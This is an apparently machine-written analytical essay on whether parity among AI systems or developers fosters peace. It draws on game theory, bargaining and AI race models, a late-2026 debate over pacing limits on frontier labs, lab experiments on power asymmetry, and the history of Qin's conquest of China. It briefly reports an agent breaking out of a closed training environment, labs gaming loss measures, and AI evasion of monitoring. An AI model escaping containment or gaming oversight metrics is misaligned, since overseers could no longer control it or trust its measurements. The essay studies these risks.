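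A player may be able to be both a partner and a rival. Murase and Baek used a supercomputer to search for strategies that manage this even when players sometimes make mistakes. Among deterministic strategies, none that remember one round qualify, and only 8 of the 65,536 that remember two rounds do. About seven trillion of those that remember three rounds qualify. One of these, which they call CAPRI, can be described in five rules. It keeps cooperating while both players do, accepts punishment for its own mistake, punishes the other player's defection once, resumes cooperation if either player cooperates after mutual defection, and otherwise defects. Two CAPRI players return to full cooperation two rounds after a mistake. In simulations, the strategy did well across a wide range of population sizes, payoffs and error rates.

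An AI agent can easily remember the three rounds that CAPRI requires, but CAPRI's guarantee assumes that both players face the same payoffs. A CAPRI player can protect itself only by defecting, and an opponent who is barely hurt by this has little reason to stop defecting.

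## Bargaining and race models: how equals come to fight or to cut safety

Strategies such as tit-for-tat depend on both players knowing what counts as cooperation and being around for the next round. Two states that dispute a border have to agree on terms first, and a war may leave one of them unable to retaliate. Two companies racing to build the same machine may have only one contest that matters. Political scientists and AI researchers have modelled both situations, and parity looks less helpful in them than in repeated games.

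### Danger follows the mismatch between power and benefits

In international relations, the balance-of-power school holds that equal states restrain each other's demands. The preponderance school holds that a much stronger state gets what it wants without fighting, since its neighbour would be foolish to resist. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, pointed out that both effects are real and oppose each other. A weaker state is more likely to accept any given demand, but its rival knows this and demands more. Powell built a bargaining model to weigh the two effects.

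In the model, two states, A and B, share a territory. A holds a share q and B holds 1 − q. They take turns proposing a new division, and the state that receives a proposal can accept it, make a counter-offer or attack. If either attacks, A wins the whole territory with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, so power is equal when p = 0.5. A loses c_A by fighting and B loses c_B, whoever wins. If each state values a share of the territory in proportion to the share's size, war is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B.

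A state gains by fighting only if war is worth more than the share it already holds. The table shows three cases in which war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

| Power and shares | A holds | War is worth to A | B holds | War is worth to B | Who gains by fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal power, equal shares (p = 0.5, q = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Neither |
| A stronger and richer (p = 0.8, q = 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Neither |
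| Equal power, A richer (p = 0.5, q = 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | B, by 0.2 |

Equal power is safe when the shares are equal and dangerous when A holds four-fifths of the territory. A four-to-one imbalance of power is also safe if the territory is divided in the same ratio. In general, A gains by fighting when p − q exceeds A's cost, and B gains when q − p exceeds B's. They can't both gain, because war destroys value. In this example, the two war payoffs add up to 0.8, while the shares add up to 1.

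So parity keeps the peace only if benefits are roughly equal too. This is a problem for the claim about AI, because parity often arises when a weaker party catches up. An AI system that reaches the strength of an established rival may at first control far fewer data centres and contracts, which puts it in the position of the dissatisfied B. The mismatch between power and benefits could be larger still between humans and AI systems, because under present law an AI system owns nothing, however strong it becomes. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AI systems hold property would narrow that gap. Brin's plan to split oversized systems also meets the condition fairly well, as long as each half gets a share of the parent's holdings that matches its power.

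### Why the model needs uncertainty to produce a war

When power is equal and A holds 0.8, B would gain from a war, but A would fall from 0.8 to 0.4. A can do better by raising B's share to 0.4 and keeping 0.6, since B then gains nothing by attacking. Powell showed that if each state knows the other's costs, the satisfied state always makes such an offer and the two never fight, whatever the distribution of power. In this model, war happens only when one state is unsure how willing the other is to fight.

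Suppose A knows only that B's cost of war is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If A concedes nothing, B attacks whenever its cost is below 0.3, so the risk of war is 30 percent. Each hundredth of the territory that A concedes lowers the risk by one percentage point, but A also gives it up when B would not have attacked anyway. If A's own cost of war is 0.1, conceding isn't worth it, and A accepts the 30 percent risk. If A's cost is 0.6, its best offer raises B's share from 0.2 to 0.3 and lowers the risk to 20 percent. If A's cost is also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the overall probability of war is 21 percent.

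Powell's formula for this version, with m for the size of the gap between p and q, is

probability of war = m − m² if m is at most 0.5, and 0.25 if m is larger.

The ceiling of 0.25 depends on the assumed range of costs, but the minimum probability of war is zero when power matches benefits, whatever each state believes about the other's costs, as long as neither enjoys taking risks. Neither school's claim therefore holds as a general rule, and Powell suggests that statistical studies of parity and war have disagreed partly because they left out how benefits were distributed.

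Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari (2020), in *A Theory of Power Wars*, reached a similar result by separating military power from political power, which in their model fixes the share of resources a player receives in peacetime. In their simplest version the players can't bargain, and the probability of war equals the mismatch between the two kinds of power. With a mismatch of 0.3 that is 30 percent, compared with 21 percent in Powell's model, where concessions remove nine points of the risk.

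AI systems that could inspect one another's code might know more about each other's intentions than governments do, which would make war rarer in Powell's model. But several of the model's simplifications fit AI systems badly. The model has only two states, so nobody can form a coalition against an attacker. In it, gaining territory doesn't make a state stronger, whereas an AI system that wins a data centre can use it to win another. The model also assumes that striking first brings no advantage and that the balance of power never changes.

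Powell's result also depends on the rules of bargaining. He compares it with an earlier model by the political scientist James Fearon, in which one state seizes something and leaves the other to accept the loss or go to war. In that model, the distribution of power has no effect on the probability of war.

### First strikes, shifting power and promises that do not bind

Fearon also explained how states can go to war even when they know everything about each other. His 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* describes *commitment problems*, in which both sides see a bargain that is better than war but at least one of them can't be trusted to keep it.

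Commitment problems can arise when striking first gives an advantage. Suppose A and B are equally strong and each holds half the territory, but whichever attacks first wins all of it with probability 0.65. If fighting costs each side 0.1, attacking first is worth 0.55 to either of them. Each would therefore need at least 0.55 of the territory to prefer peace, which adds up to 1.1, so no division removes the incentive to attack. Both would prefer a peace in which neither strikes, but neither can rely on the other's promise. At this cost, the problem arises once the first attacker's chance of winning exceeds 0.6.

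This is Hobbes's argument that equals do well to strike first, put into numbers, but parity neither creates nor removes the danger. If A is stronger and wins with probability 0.9 when it strikes first, while B wins with probability 0.4 when B does, attacking first is worth 0.8 to A and 0.3 to B, which again adds up to 1.1.

The commitment problem that matters most for AI arises when power is shifting. Suppose A and B are equal this year, but both know that from next year B would win a war with probability 0.9. They divide the territory every year for ten years. A war would settle ownership for the remaining years and reduce each side's payoff by 0.1 a year.

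1. If A attacks now, it can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 a year, or 4 over the ten years.
2. If A waits, B can expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 a year from fighting later, so B will accept no less than that. A is left with at most 0.2 a year for nine years, or 1.8.
3. Even if B hands over the whole territory this year, A ends up with 1 + 1.8 = 2.8, which is less than 4.

A therefore attacks while it is still B's equal. Both would rather keep half each for the full ten years, which is worth 5 to each, than fight a war, which is worth 4. B would promise this split, but A knows that B will be able to insist on more next year.

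War becomes hard to avoid when the balance of power changes a great deal between one bargain and the next. In this example, B can still offer A enough to prevent war if B's future chance of winning stays below about 0.77. If B gains strength slowly, it can compensate A a little at a time.

Herrera and colleagues found a related problem in a two-period version of their model with bargaining. The players always reach a deal in the last period, but they may fight in the first because they can't write a contract about how power will develop afterwards. Players who look ahead can also be more belligerent than short-sighted ones, since winning a battle improves their later position. Patience supports cooperation in repeated games, but when power is shifting it can give the declining side a stronger reason to fight now.

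Economic growth usually shifts the balance between states over decades. If the balance between AI systems can shift in weeks, they would need to renew any bargain often, and each renewal could come after a large change. The jumps in capability that worry Goldstein are the most dangerous case. The speed of takeoff cancels out of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simplest model, but it strongly affects whether two systems can keep a bargain.

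AI systems might have ways to bind themselves that states lack. A system could give a rival control over part of its hardware, or prove that its code rules out an attack. But a proof about code would bind only until someone rewrote the code or trained a successor, and the rising side would have good reason to do either.

### A race in which parity is the most dangerous case

Rivals can also do great harm without attacking each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI and can speed up by neglecting safety. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

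A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for *enmity*. The team doesn't care who succeeds if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. If the lead is 0.2, enmity is 0.5 and the leader plans a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up can win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4, which gives it almost a 0.4 chance of success. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability 0.6, but the runner-up values that success at only 0.5, for an expected value of 0.3. The runner-up would therefore overtake, so the leader has to lower its own safety to stay in front.

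At a safety level of 0.4 the pressure stops. The runner-up would now have to go down to 0.2 to win, and letting the leader win is also worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The leader wins, with a 60 percent chance of disaster. In general, with Δ for the lead, the runner-up is indifferent when s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives

s = Δ/e,

or full safety if the lead is at least as large as the enmity. With the same enmity, a lead of 0.5 would allow full precautions. If the top two teams are exactly equal, the leader's safety is zero and disaster is certain. The more capable team wins in any case, so the race doesn't change who builds the AI. It only makes the AI more dangerous.

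Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and what the teams know. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, so a high μ means skill counts for more than cutting corners. The table gives the probability of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when enmity is 0.5.

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
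|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When capabilities are public, this is because the top two teams tend to be closer in capability when there are more teams. The average gap between them is μ/(n + 1), where n is the number of teams, so it falls from μ/3 with two teams to μ/6 with five. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against four others.

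These results count against two ideas that looked promising as protection against attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model supports having many closely matched systems, but in a race to build such systems, many closely matched teams are the problem. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams. They add that dividing a team would help only in special situations, and only if the parts could somehow forget each other's capabilities. Brin's proposal to split large systems would be such a division, but the halves would know exactly how strong their rivals were.

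The model is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', though knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own, as in the columns for μ = 1. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later found that teams compete less when they discover they are far apart and race harder when they discover they are close. Information about rivals therefore mostly reduces safety when teams are nearly equal.

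### Races between developers who copy what works

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, disaster is certain at exact parity because a team can always beat its equal by being very slightly less careful. The result is milder if developers can't undercut each other by such small amounts. In 2020 The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts published an evolutionary model in which otherwise equal developers either take precautions or skip them, and tend to copy whoever earns more. Skipping precautions makes a developer faster by a factor v but carries a risk r of losing everything.

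Suppose the prize is close and worth much more than anything developers earn along the way. Let the prize per unit of time be 1 for a race run at the careful pace. Two careful developers get 1/2 each. Reckless developers finish v times as fast but lose everything with probability r, so two of them get v(1 − r)/2 each on average. A reckless developer racing a careful one gets v(1 − r) on average, and the careful one gets nothing.

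Let v be how many times as fast a developer is without precautions, and r the risk of skipping them. Both developers do better with precautions if v(1 − r) is less than 1. But in a population that is half careful and half reckless, careful developers average 1/4 and reckless ones average 3v(1 − r)/4, so recklessness spreads whenever v(1 − r) is more than 1/3. If v is 1.5, recklessness spreads at any risk below 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, this is a social dilemma, because the developers would do better if they all took precautions. Above 78 percent, equals become careful without outside pressure.

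Below 33 percent, the developers face no dilemma, because both gain on average by taking the risk. But this basic version assumes that a disaster harms only the reckless developer, which loses its own gains. A serious AI accident could also harm people who had no share in the prize.

If the prize is far away, developers have time to respond to each other. A developer who takes precautions only as long as its rival does will fall behind a reckless rival once, then match its speed. Whether precautions spread then depends mostly on whether the risk is large enough to justify the lost speed. This is reciprocity again, and it works only if the race is long and developers can see whether their rivals are being careful.

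In 2022 Theodor Cimpeanu, working with the same four researchers, placed the developers on networks. The dilemma shrank considerably when a few developers had far more connections than the rest. Unequal influence helped in that model, partly because a regulator could focus on the few developers whom the others would copy.

### Near-equal laboratories and the limits proposed in November 2026

The leading AI laboratories at the end of 2026 look much like the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model that know each other's capabilities, since testing firms publish scores that put several laboratories close together. But people run these laboratories, and those people would die in the same disaster as their rivals, courts can punish them, and their staff can resign. The laboratories' conduct is therefore evidence about human organisations under parity, and only indirectly about AI systems. Simulated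 crises between language models test the systems more directly.

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that laboratories agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. The document also credits commercial competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power. These positions are compatible if competition restrains the competitors in some respects and drives them to take risks in others, as the models roughly imply.

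*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits would loosen as safety methods improve, and that a laboratory would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared because cautious laboratories would otherwise fall behind. It says it suspended work on its strongest models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent broke out of a closed training environment. But the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Without a checker, even a laboratory that wants to reciprocate can't tell whether its rivals are complying.

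The suggested yardstick is *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed it a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A closely related measure, *pretraining loss*, tracks the same ability after the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Neither measures what the model gains later from reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards for solving problems.

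Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer of Anthropic, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on a general measure of capability, where o3 scored 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that GPT-4o had about the same loss as o3 but scored only 127.

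Kaplan also warned that a laboratory could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on the first stage of training would push laboratories to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Rivals who agree to stop competing in one respect may compete harder in another, which in this case could be more dangerous. He would therefore also track capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

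Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how to cheat on the perplexity measure. A very capable model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity. An auditor would notice that, but might miss subtler tricks.

They also describe what amounts to a commitment problem. If laboratories stop at a given perplexity but keep inventing better training methods, each builds up progress that it isn't using. A laboratory that later breaks the limit could very quickly return close to the original trend. That jump could grow the longer the limit holds, so the agreement may become harder to trust over time. A limit would also let followers catch up with a leader that has stopped. If the agreement then collapses, the smaller leads mean less safety under the formula s = Δ/e.

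Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would do more good than harm. Almost any way of slowing down leaves unused capacity that a defector could exploit, and even a temporary delay gives safety research more time. They also want the agreement to restrict new training methods and a reasonable third party to judge compliance. That third party would need to know how far each laboratory had progressed. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, near-equals race harder when they have such information about each other, so it may be better for laboratories to show the details to an auditor than to publish them.

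Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a different way for near-equals to restrain one another, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also speeds up the race to superintelligence by taking part in it, and that a company in second place could set the same example. Mowshowitz still accepts that the effect on recruitment is real and usually good. It works because rival companies need the same scarce people, some of whom care about safety. AI systems that could copy themselves instead of recruiting would not face that pressure.

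## Experiments with people given equal and unequal power

In the models of bargaining and racing, theorists deduce what equals will do from their payoffs. Experimenters can instead assign power at random, keep the other rules fixed and observe how people behave. Hauser and colleagues did this with wealth and productivity. Others have varied more direct kinds of power, such as the power to take what others produce, to replace a partner, to punish or to win a fight.

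### Bosses and kings

In *Bosses and Kings*, Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011) divided 280 students into 70 groups of four, and each group played a single round. In the public goods version, each person had $10 and decided how much to put into a group fund. The experimenters tripled the contributions and split the fund equally, so a contributed dollar produced $3 for the group but returned 75 cents to the contributor. In the common-pool version, the fund started with $120 and each person could withdraw up to $30, but every $3 withdrawn was worth $1 to the person who took it. In both versions, a group earned $120 if everyone cooperated fully and $40 if nobody did.

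In some groups, all four people chose at the same time. In others, three chose first and the fourth, the "boss", saw their choices before making the same kind of choice. A "king" also moved last but could take everything in the fund. Comparing bosses with kings separates the advantage of moving last from the power to take.

Average earnings were highest among equals, lower with a boss and lowest with a king. The table gives the p-value for each difference in the final size of the fund. The p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least that large if the type of power had no effect.

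| Comparison | Public goods | Common pool |
|---|---|---|
| Equals and boss | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| Equals and king | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Boss and king | 0.11 | below 0.005 |

Only the king had a clear effect in both versions. The boss's effect was borderline in one and undetectable in the other, but the equal and boss conditions had only seven to nine groups each, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The average choices imply that public goods groups earned about $80 with a boss and $71 with a king, and common-pool groups with a king earned about $55.

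Even before the king acted, the three people who moved first cooperated significantly less than people did among equals, presumably because they expected to lose what they put in. This supports parity in the specific sense that nobody should be able to seize what the others produce.

With only one round, nobody could retaliate later, so the experiment leaves out the main reason parity is supposed to help. In *Power asymmetry in repeated play of provision and appropriation games*, Cox, Sadiraj and Walker (2024) had people play similar games repeatedly. Unequal power still reduced total earnings, and it did more harm in the common-pool version than in the public goods version. The powerful player earned more than the others only in the common-pool version.

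### The power to replace a partner

Unequal power can also increase cooperation. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) had 167 students in Germany play 60 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each group, one "double player" played separate games with two "single players". If both players in a game cooperated, each earned 30 cents, and if both defected, each earned 10 cents. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 cents and the cooperator nothing. In 29 of the 46 groups, a third single player sat idle and earned nothing, and every ten rounds the double player could swap one of the active partners for the idle one.

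| | Without replacement | With replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Double players' cooperation rate | 38.6% | 45.3% |
| Single players' cooperation rate | 42.4% | 55.2% |
| Double players' earnings per game | 20.7 cents | 24.3 cents |
| Single players' earnings per game | 18.8 cents | 19.4 cents |

Both sides cooperated more when the double player could replace partners. Joint earnings rose by 4.2 cents per game, but 3.6 cents of that went to the double player. Three single players shared two places, so one was always idle. Counting idle rounds, a single player earned about €7.80 over the whole experiment, compared with about €11.30 in the groups without replacement.

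Many double players used their power for extortion, which in theory works badly between equals. Hilbe and colleagues counted a double player as an extortioner if the player's cooperation rate was at least 10 percent lower than the partners' and the least cooperative partner earned less than the most cooperative one, so that partners still benefited from cooperating. Thirteen of the 29 double players who could replace partners met both conditions, compared with only one of the 17 who could not.

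The difference comes entirely from the first condition. About three-quarters of double players rewarded cooperation, whether or not they could replace anyone. But the share who cooperated much less than their partners rose from 3 of 17 without the power to replace partners to 15 of 29 with it. That power allowed players to give less in return for their partners' cooperation.

Extortioners cooperated after 43 percent of their partners' cooperative moves, while the partners cooperated after 78 percent of the extortioners'. The extortioners earned 27.1 cents per game and their partners 16.1. In the other groups with replacement, each side earned 22.1 cents. Extortion therefore shifted earnings from the partners to the extortioners without reducing the total much. These figures probably exaggerate what extortion gains, since people chose whether to extort and the definition of extortion partly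 selects groups in which it worked.

Hilbe and colleagues note that in earlier experiments between equals, people soon resisted extortion, even though resisting cost them money. In this experiment, the few single players who resisted usually lost their places. AI systems may often have this kind of power over one another, because copies of a model are cheap and interchangeable. Two systems with identical skills and hardware would still be unequal if only one could easily find another partner.

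### Deference and shared norms

People may cooperate with a powerful partner because of what that partner could do to them. This *deference* lasts only as long as the partner's power. People who follow a *shared norm* cooperate with weak and powerful partners alike.

Two experiments with a total of 240 players help distinguish deference from a shared norm. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, had pairs play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. After each round, either player could pay one unit to punish the other. Punishment cost the target one unit if it came from a "weak" player and four if it came from a "strong" one. Everyone played one game with a partner of the same type and one with a partner of the other type.

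*Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner’s Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2016) describes a second version, in which players chose how long to cooperate, from zero to five seconds. Punishment from a strong player now took six units from the target.

| Player | Partner | Rounds cooperated (2015) | Median seconds of cooperation (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
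| Weak | Weak | 70% | 2.51 |
| Weak | Strong | 77% | 3.32 |
| Strong | Weak | 78% | 3.24 |
| Strong | Strong | 84% | 3.85 |

Weak and strong players alike cooperated more with a strong partner. Equality itself seems to have made no difference. In the 2015 experiment, cooperation averaged 77 percent across the two kinds of equal pair and 77.5 percent in the unequal pairs. Two strong players cooperated most and two weak players least. Cooperation depended on how much harm a partner could do, so making AI systems equal by disarming them might reduce it.

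These cooperation rates leave out rounds that either player chose to skip. In 2015, weak players skipped 19 percent of rounds with a strong partner and 12 percent with a weak one. Some of them apparently skipped rounds to avoid playing a strong partner.

The threat of punishment seems to have encouraged cooperation better than punishment itself. In neither experiment did punishing a less cooperative partner make that partner cooperate more in the next round. In the 2015 experiment, punishment backfired between two strong players. A player who had defected against a cooperative partner switched to cooperation 71 percent of the time if the partner did not punish, but only 22 percent if the partner did. Bone and colleagues suggest that knowing a partner could do serious harm may deter people from defecting, even though actual punishment provokes them.

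Deference explains only part of this behaviour. In the 2015 study, players who had been caught defecting sometimes retaliated against strong partners who punished them, but never against weak ones. If they were acting out of fear, we would expect the opposite. Bone and colleagues think that punishment from a strong player may seem illegitimate because it looks like an attempt to get ahead. But players had few chances to retaliate, and in the 2016 study, whether players were strong or weak made no clear difference to retaliation.

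Fear also can't explain why people cooperated with weak partners in at least 70 percent of rounds. Reciprocity is a better explanation. In the 2015 study, players who had just defected switched to cooperation 48 percent of the time if their partner had cooperated, and 10 percent of the time if their partner had also defected. Having a strong partner raised a player's cooperation rate by only 6 or 7 percentage points.

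Neither reciprocity nor deference is a norm that would protect outsiders. Each pair played alone, so nobody could object to or punish the mistreatment of a third person.

### Fights between near-equals

In two further experiments, people could fight over a prize, which tests the bargaining models more directly. Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2013), in *When Parity Promotes Peace*, had pairs compete for a prize worth 100. The players could agree to settle by coin flip. If either refused, each spent money on fighting, and each player's chance of winning depended on their spending multiplied by their strength.

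In theory, a player four times as strong as the other could expect 64 from fighting, more than the 50 from a coin flip. A player 1.5 times as strong could expect only 36. The theory therefore predicted that very unequal pairs would always fight and nearly equal pairs never would. The very unequal pairs actually fought 63 percent of the time, and the nearly equal pairs 40 percent.

When pairs could settle the dispute peacefully with a coin flip, parity made fights rarer, but near-equals spent more when they fought, so the two effects cancelled out. After subtracting what they spent on fighting, pairs kept an average of 76 out of 100 whether they were nearly equal or very unequal. Without the coin flip, near-equal pairs kept only 45, compared with 55 for very unequal pairs.

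The coin gives both sides an equal chance regardless of their strength, which creates Powell's mismatch between power and benefits. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, varied the peace terms as well as the players' strength. In some pairs, the computer proposed a split in proportion to each side's chance of winning a fight. Unequal power then had no significant effect on how often people fought, as Powell's argument would suggest. In other pairs, the players simultaneously named the shares they wanted and fought if the demands added up to more than the prize. Here unequal pairs fought more often. Near-equals can guess that half each is acceptable, but unequal players have no such obvious division.

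Matching the proposed splits to the players' power did not eliminate fighting. In very unequal pairs, the computer offered the weaker player 22 percent of the prize, while fighting would have earned that player only about 5 percent on average. Yet weaker players caused more of the fights over proposed splits than stronger players did. They may have preferred a small chance of winning everything to an unfair division.

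### The norms people bring into the laboratory

The experimenters assigned power at random, so the differences between conditions are effects of power. But the size of those effects depends on ideas of fairness that participants already had. In *Bosses and Kings*, participants played only once and anonymously, so purely selfish equals would have contributed nothing and left nothing in the common pool. Instead, groups of equals earned well above the $40 minimum.

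The kings also took less than they could have. In the public goods version, the three other players' contributions put an average of about $48 into the fund, and kings removed an average of 63 cents. In the common-pool version, the others left about $40 of what they could have withdrawn. Kings took the $30 that any player could take, plus about $18 of that $40. The two versions offered the same payoffs, so a selfish king would have emptied the fund in both.

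Cox and colleagues attribute the gap to reciprocity. Kings seem to have treated it as a kindness when people gave up their own money, and as less of one when people left money in a common pool. The comparison is somewhat weak statistically, because the researchers doubled the number of groups with kings after noticing the gap. Of the 29 double players who could replace partners, 16 also showed restraint by not becoming extortioners.

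An AI system that cared only about its own payoff would have no such scruples. It would take everything as king, extort whenever that raised its payoff, and contribute nothing to a one-round game among equals. For such systems, the experiments probably understate the harm that unequal power does and overstate how readily equals cooperate when they won't interact again. Language models may have picked up some of the same habits from human writing, and researchers have begun to test this by having them play a version of the *Bosses and Kings* experiment.

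The stakes were also very small. Taking $3 from the common pool earned a king only 25 cents more than leaving it there. A strong player's punishment cost its target 24 pence in the 2015 experiment and 12 pence in 2016. The main dangers in the models of war between AI systems are that one side can permanently disable a rival or use one victory to become stronger for the next, and no player could do either in these experiments.

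In another way, the experiments may make unequal power look worse than it would be elsewhere. Unlike Hart's rough equals, the three people under a king could not join forces. They could not talk to one another, agree to withhold their contributions or depose the king.

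## The historical record of balances of power among states

Weak states can form an alliance against a strong one, unlike the people under a king in the laboratory. States also have much more at stake, and historians can follow some groups of them for centuries. Writers who compare rival AI systems to balanced states usually have modern Europe in mind, which is only a small part of the historical record.

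In 1953 the political scientist Ernst Haas counted eight meanings of "balance of power". People who use the phrase often conflate three claims: that states tend towards rough equality, that rough equality prevents war, and that it leads states to adopt common rules. Historical evidence could support any one of these claims and contradict the others.

### Whether states tend towards balance

Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known argument for such a tendency in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). States have no government above them, and each wants to survive. If one of them threatens to dominate the rest, the others will build up their own forces, copy its methods or ally against it. A balance can arise even if no state wants one. Waltz's two conditions, the lack of a common superior and the wish to survive, could hold for AI systems too. If Waltz is right, parity among them would restore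 itself, and nobody would have to split up oversized systems as Brin proposes.

Scholars had tested balance-of-power theory almost entirely on modern Europe until William Wohlforth and eight co-authors published *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007). They examined eight cases spanning more than 2,000 years and found them inconsistent with any general tendency towards balance. The cases include the Assyrian empire, the Greek cities' dealings with Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. The companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), describes the outcome "over and over again" as *hegemony*, in which one state effectively controls the foreign policy of others.

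Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons why threatened states may fail to stop a rising one. An alliance protects every state that the rising power might have attacked, including those that contribute nothing, so each would rather leave the effort to the others, as in the public goods game. The rising state can also win over opponents by offering them a share of what it conquers. Its neighbours may disagree about which of several strong states is the most dangerous, and defeating one may make it easier for another to dominate. Threatened states could copy the rising state's army or tax system, but such reforms usually hurt powerful people at home, who resist them.

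The balance of power also depends heavily on whether rulers can tax and govern the land they conquer. Those who can grow stronger with every victory, while others are soon overstretched.

### How Qin conquered the other Chinese states

Nearly all of these problems arose in ancient China, which *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (Hui 2004) compares with early modern Europe. For more than three centuries, the Chinese states behaved much as Waltz would expect. An alliance led by Qi checked the southern state of Chu in 656 BC, and Jin checked it again in 632. Later Wu, Wei and Qi each became strong enough to threaten their neighbours, and each failed in turn.

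Qin, in the far west, was weaker than the other great powers until it began reforms in 356 BC. Its rulers replaced nobles with officials chosen for merit, gave land to every registered man, taxed almost everything above subsistence and introduced universal conscription. In the three centuries before the reforms, Qin started 11 of the 161 wars that involved a great power. Between 356 and 221 BC, it started 51 of 95 such wars and won 47 of those 51.

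The other six leading states had strong reasons to unite, and some strategists urged them to, but they responded jointly to Qin's 51 wars only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the three that beat it did not win decisively enough to stop its rise. Of the 95 wars, 27 involved fighting among the six, and Qin often invaded a state that was already at war with a neighbour.

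For decades it was also unclear that Qin was the main threat. Qi was stronger until about 288 BC, and Qin helped turn the other states against Qi. The alliance that crushed Qi in 284 BC did what Waltz expects threatened states to do, but it also removed Qin's strongest rival.

Qin was good at breaking alliances too. In 312 BC its king offered Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to abandon its ally Qi. Chu agreed but received only 6 *li*. Chu attacked Qin in anger and, without help from Qi, lost badly. In 247 BC an alliance under a single general from Wei defeated Qin. Qin then bribed officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. Wei's king dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved.

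By 257 BC Qin held about half the territory of the system, and the other six states together could no longer match it. Qin killed so many enemy soldiers that the losers could not easily recover, and it used the land it took as a base for further campaigns. Between 230 and 221 BC it conquered the six one at a time.

The other six states needed to stop Qin early, when it still looked like one ambitious state among several. By the time they saw the danger clearly, Qin had gained so much that they could no longer stop it. The balance in China had survived several earlier bids for domination, but it ended when Qin succeeded.

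### Why no state conquered Europe

Hui thinks Europe escaped the same fate partly because its strongest rulers were bad at conquest. The kings of France and the Habsburgs hired mercenaries, borrowed heavily and sold public offices. These methods raised armies quickly but kept both governments close to bankruptcy, and their wars often changed little because neither side could defeat the other decisively. Revolutionary France introduced conscription and reformed its taxes, and by 1810 Napoleon had come close to dominating the continent. The apparent European balance therefore depended partly on the weakness of the would-be conquerors, and that kind of balance lasts only until one of them reforms.

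The European powers may not have wanted a balance either. Sofka argues that the major states of the eighteenth century sought primacy, and that any balance among them was at most an unintended effect. Waltz could accept this, since his argument doesn't depend on what states intend. Sofka's claim is a bigger problem for anyone who expects rivals in balance to come to value restraint.

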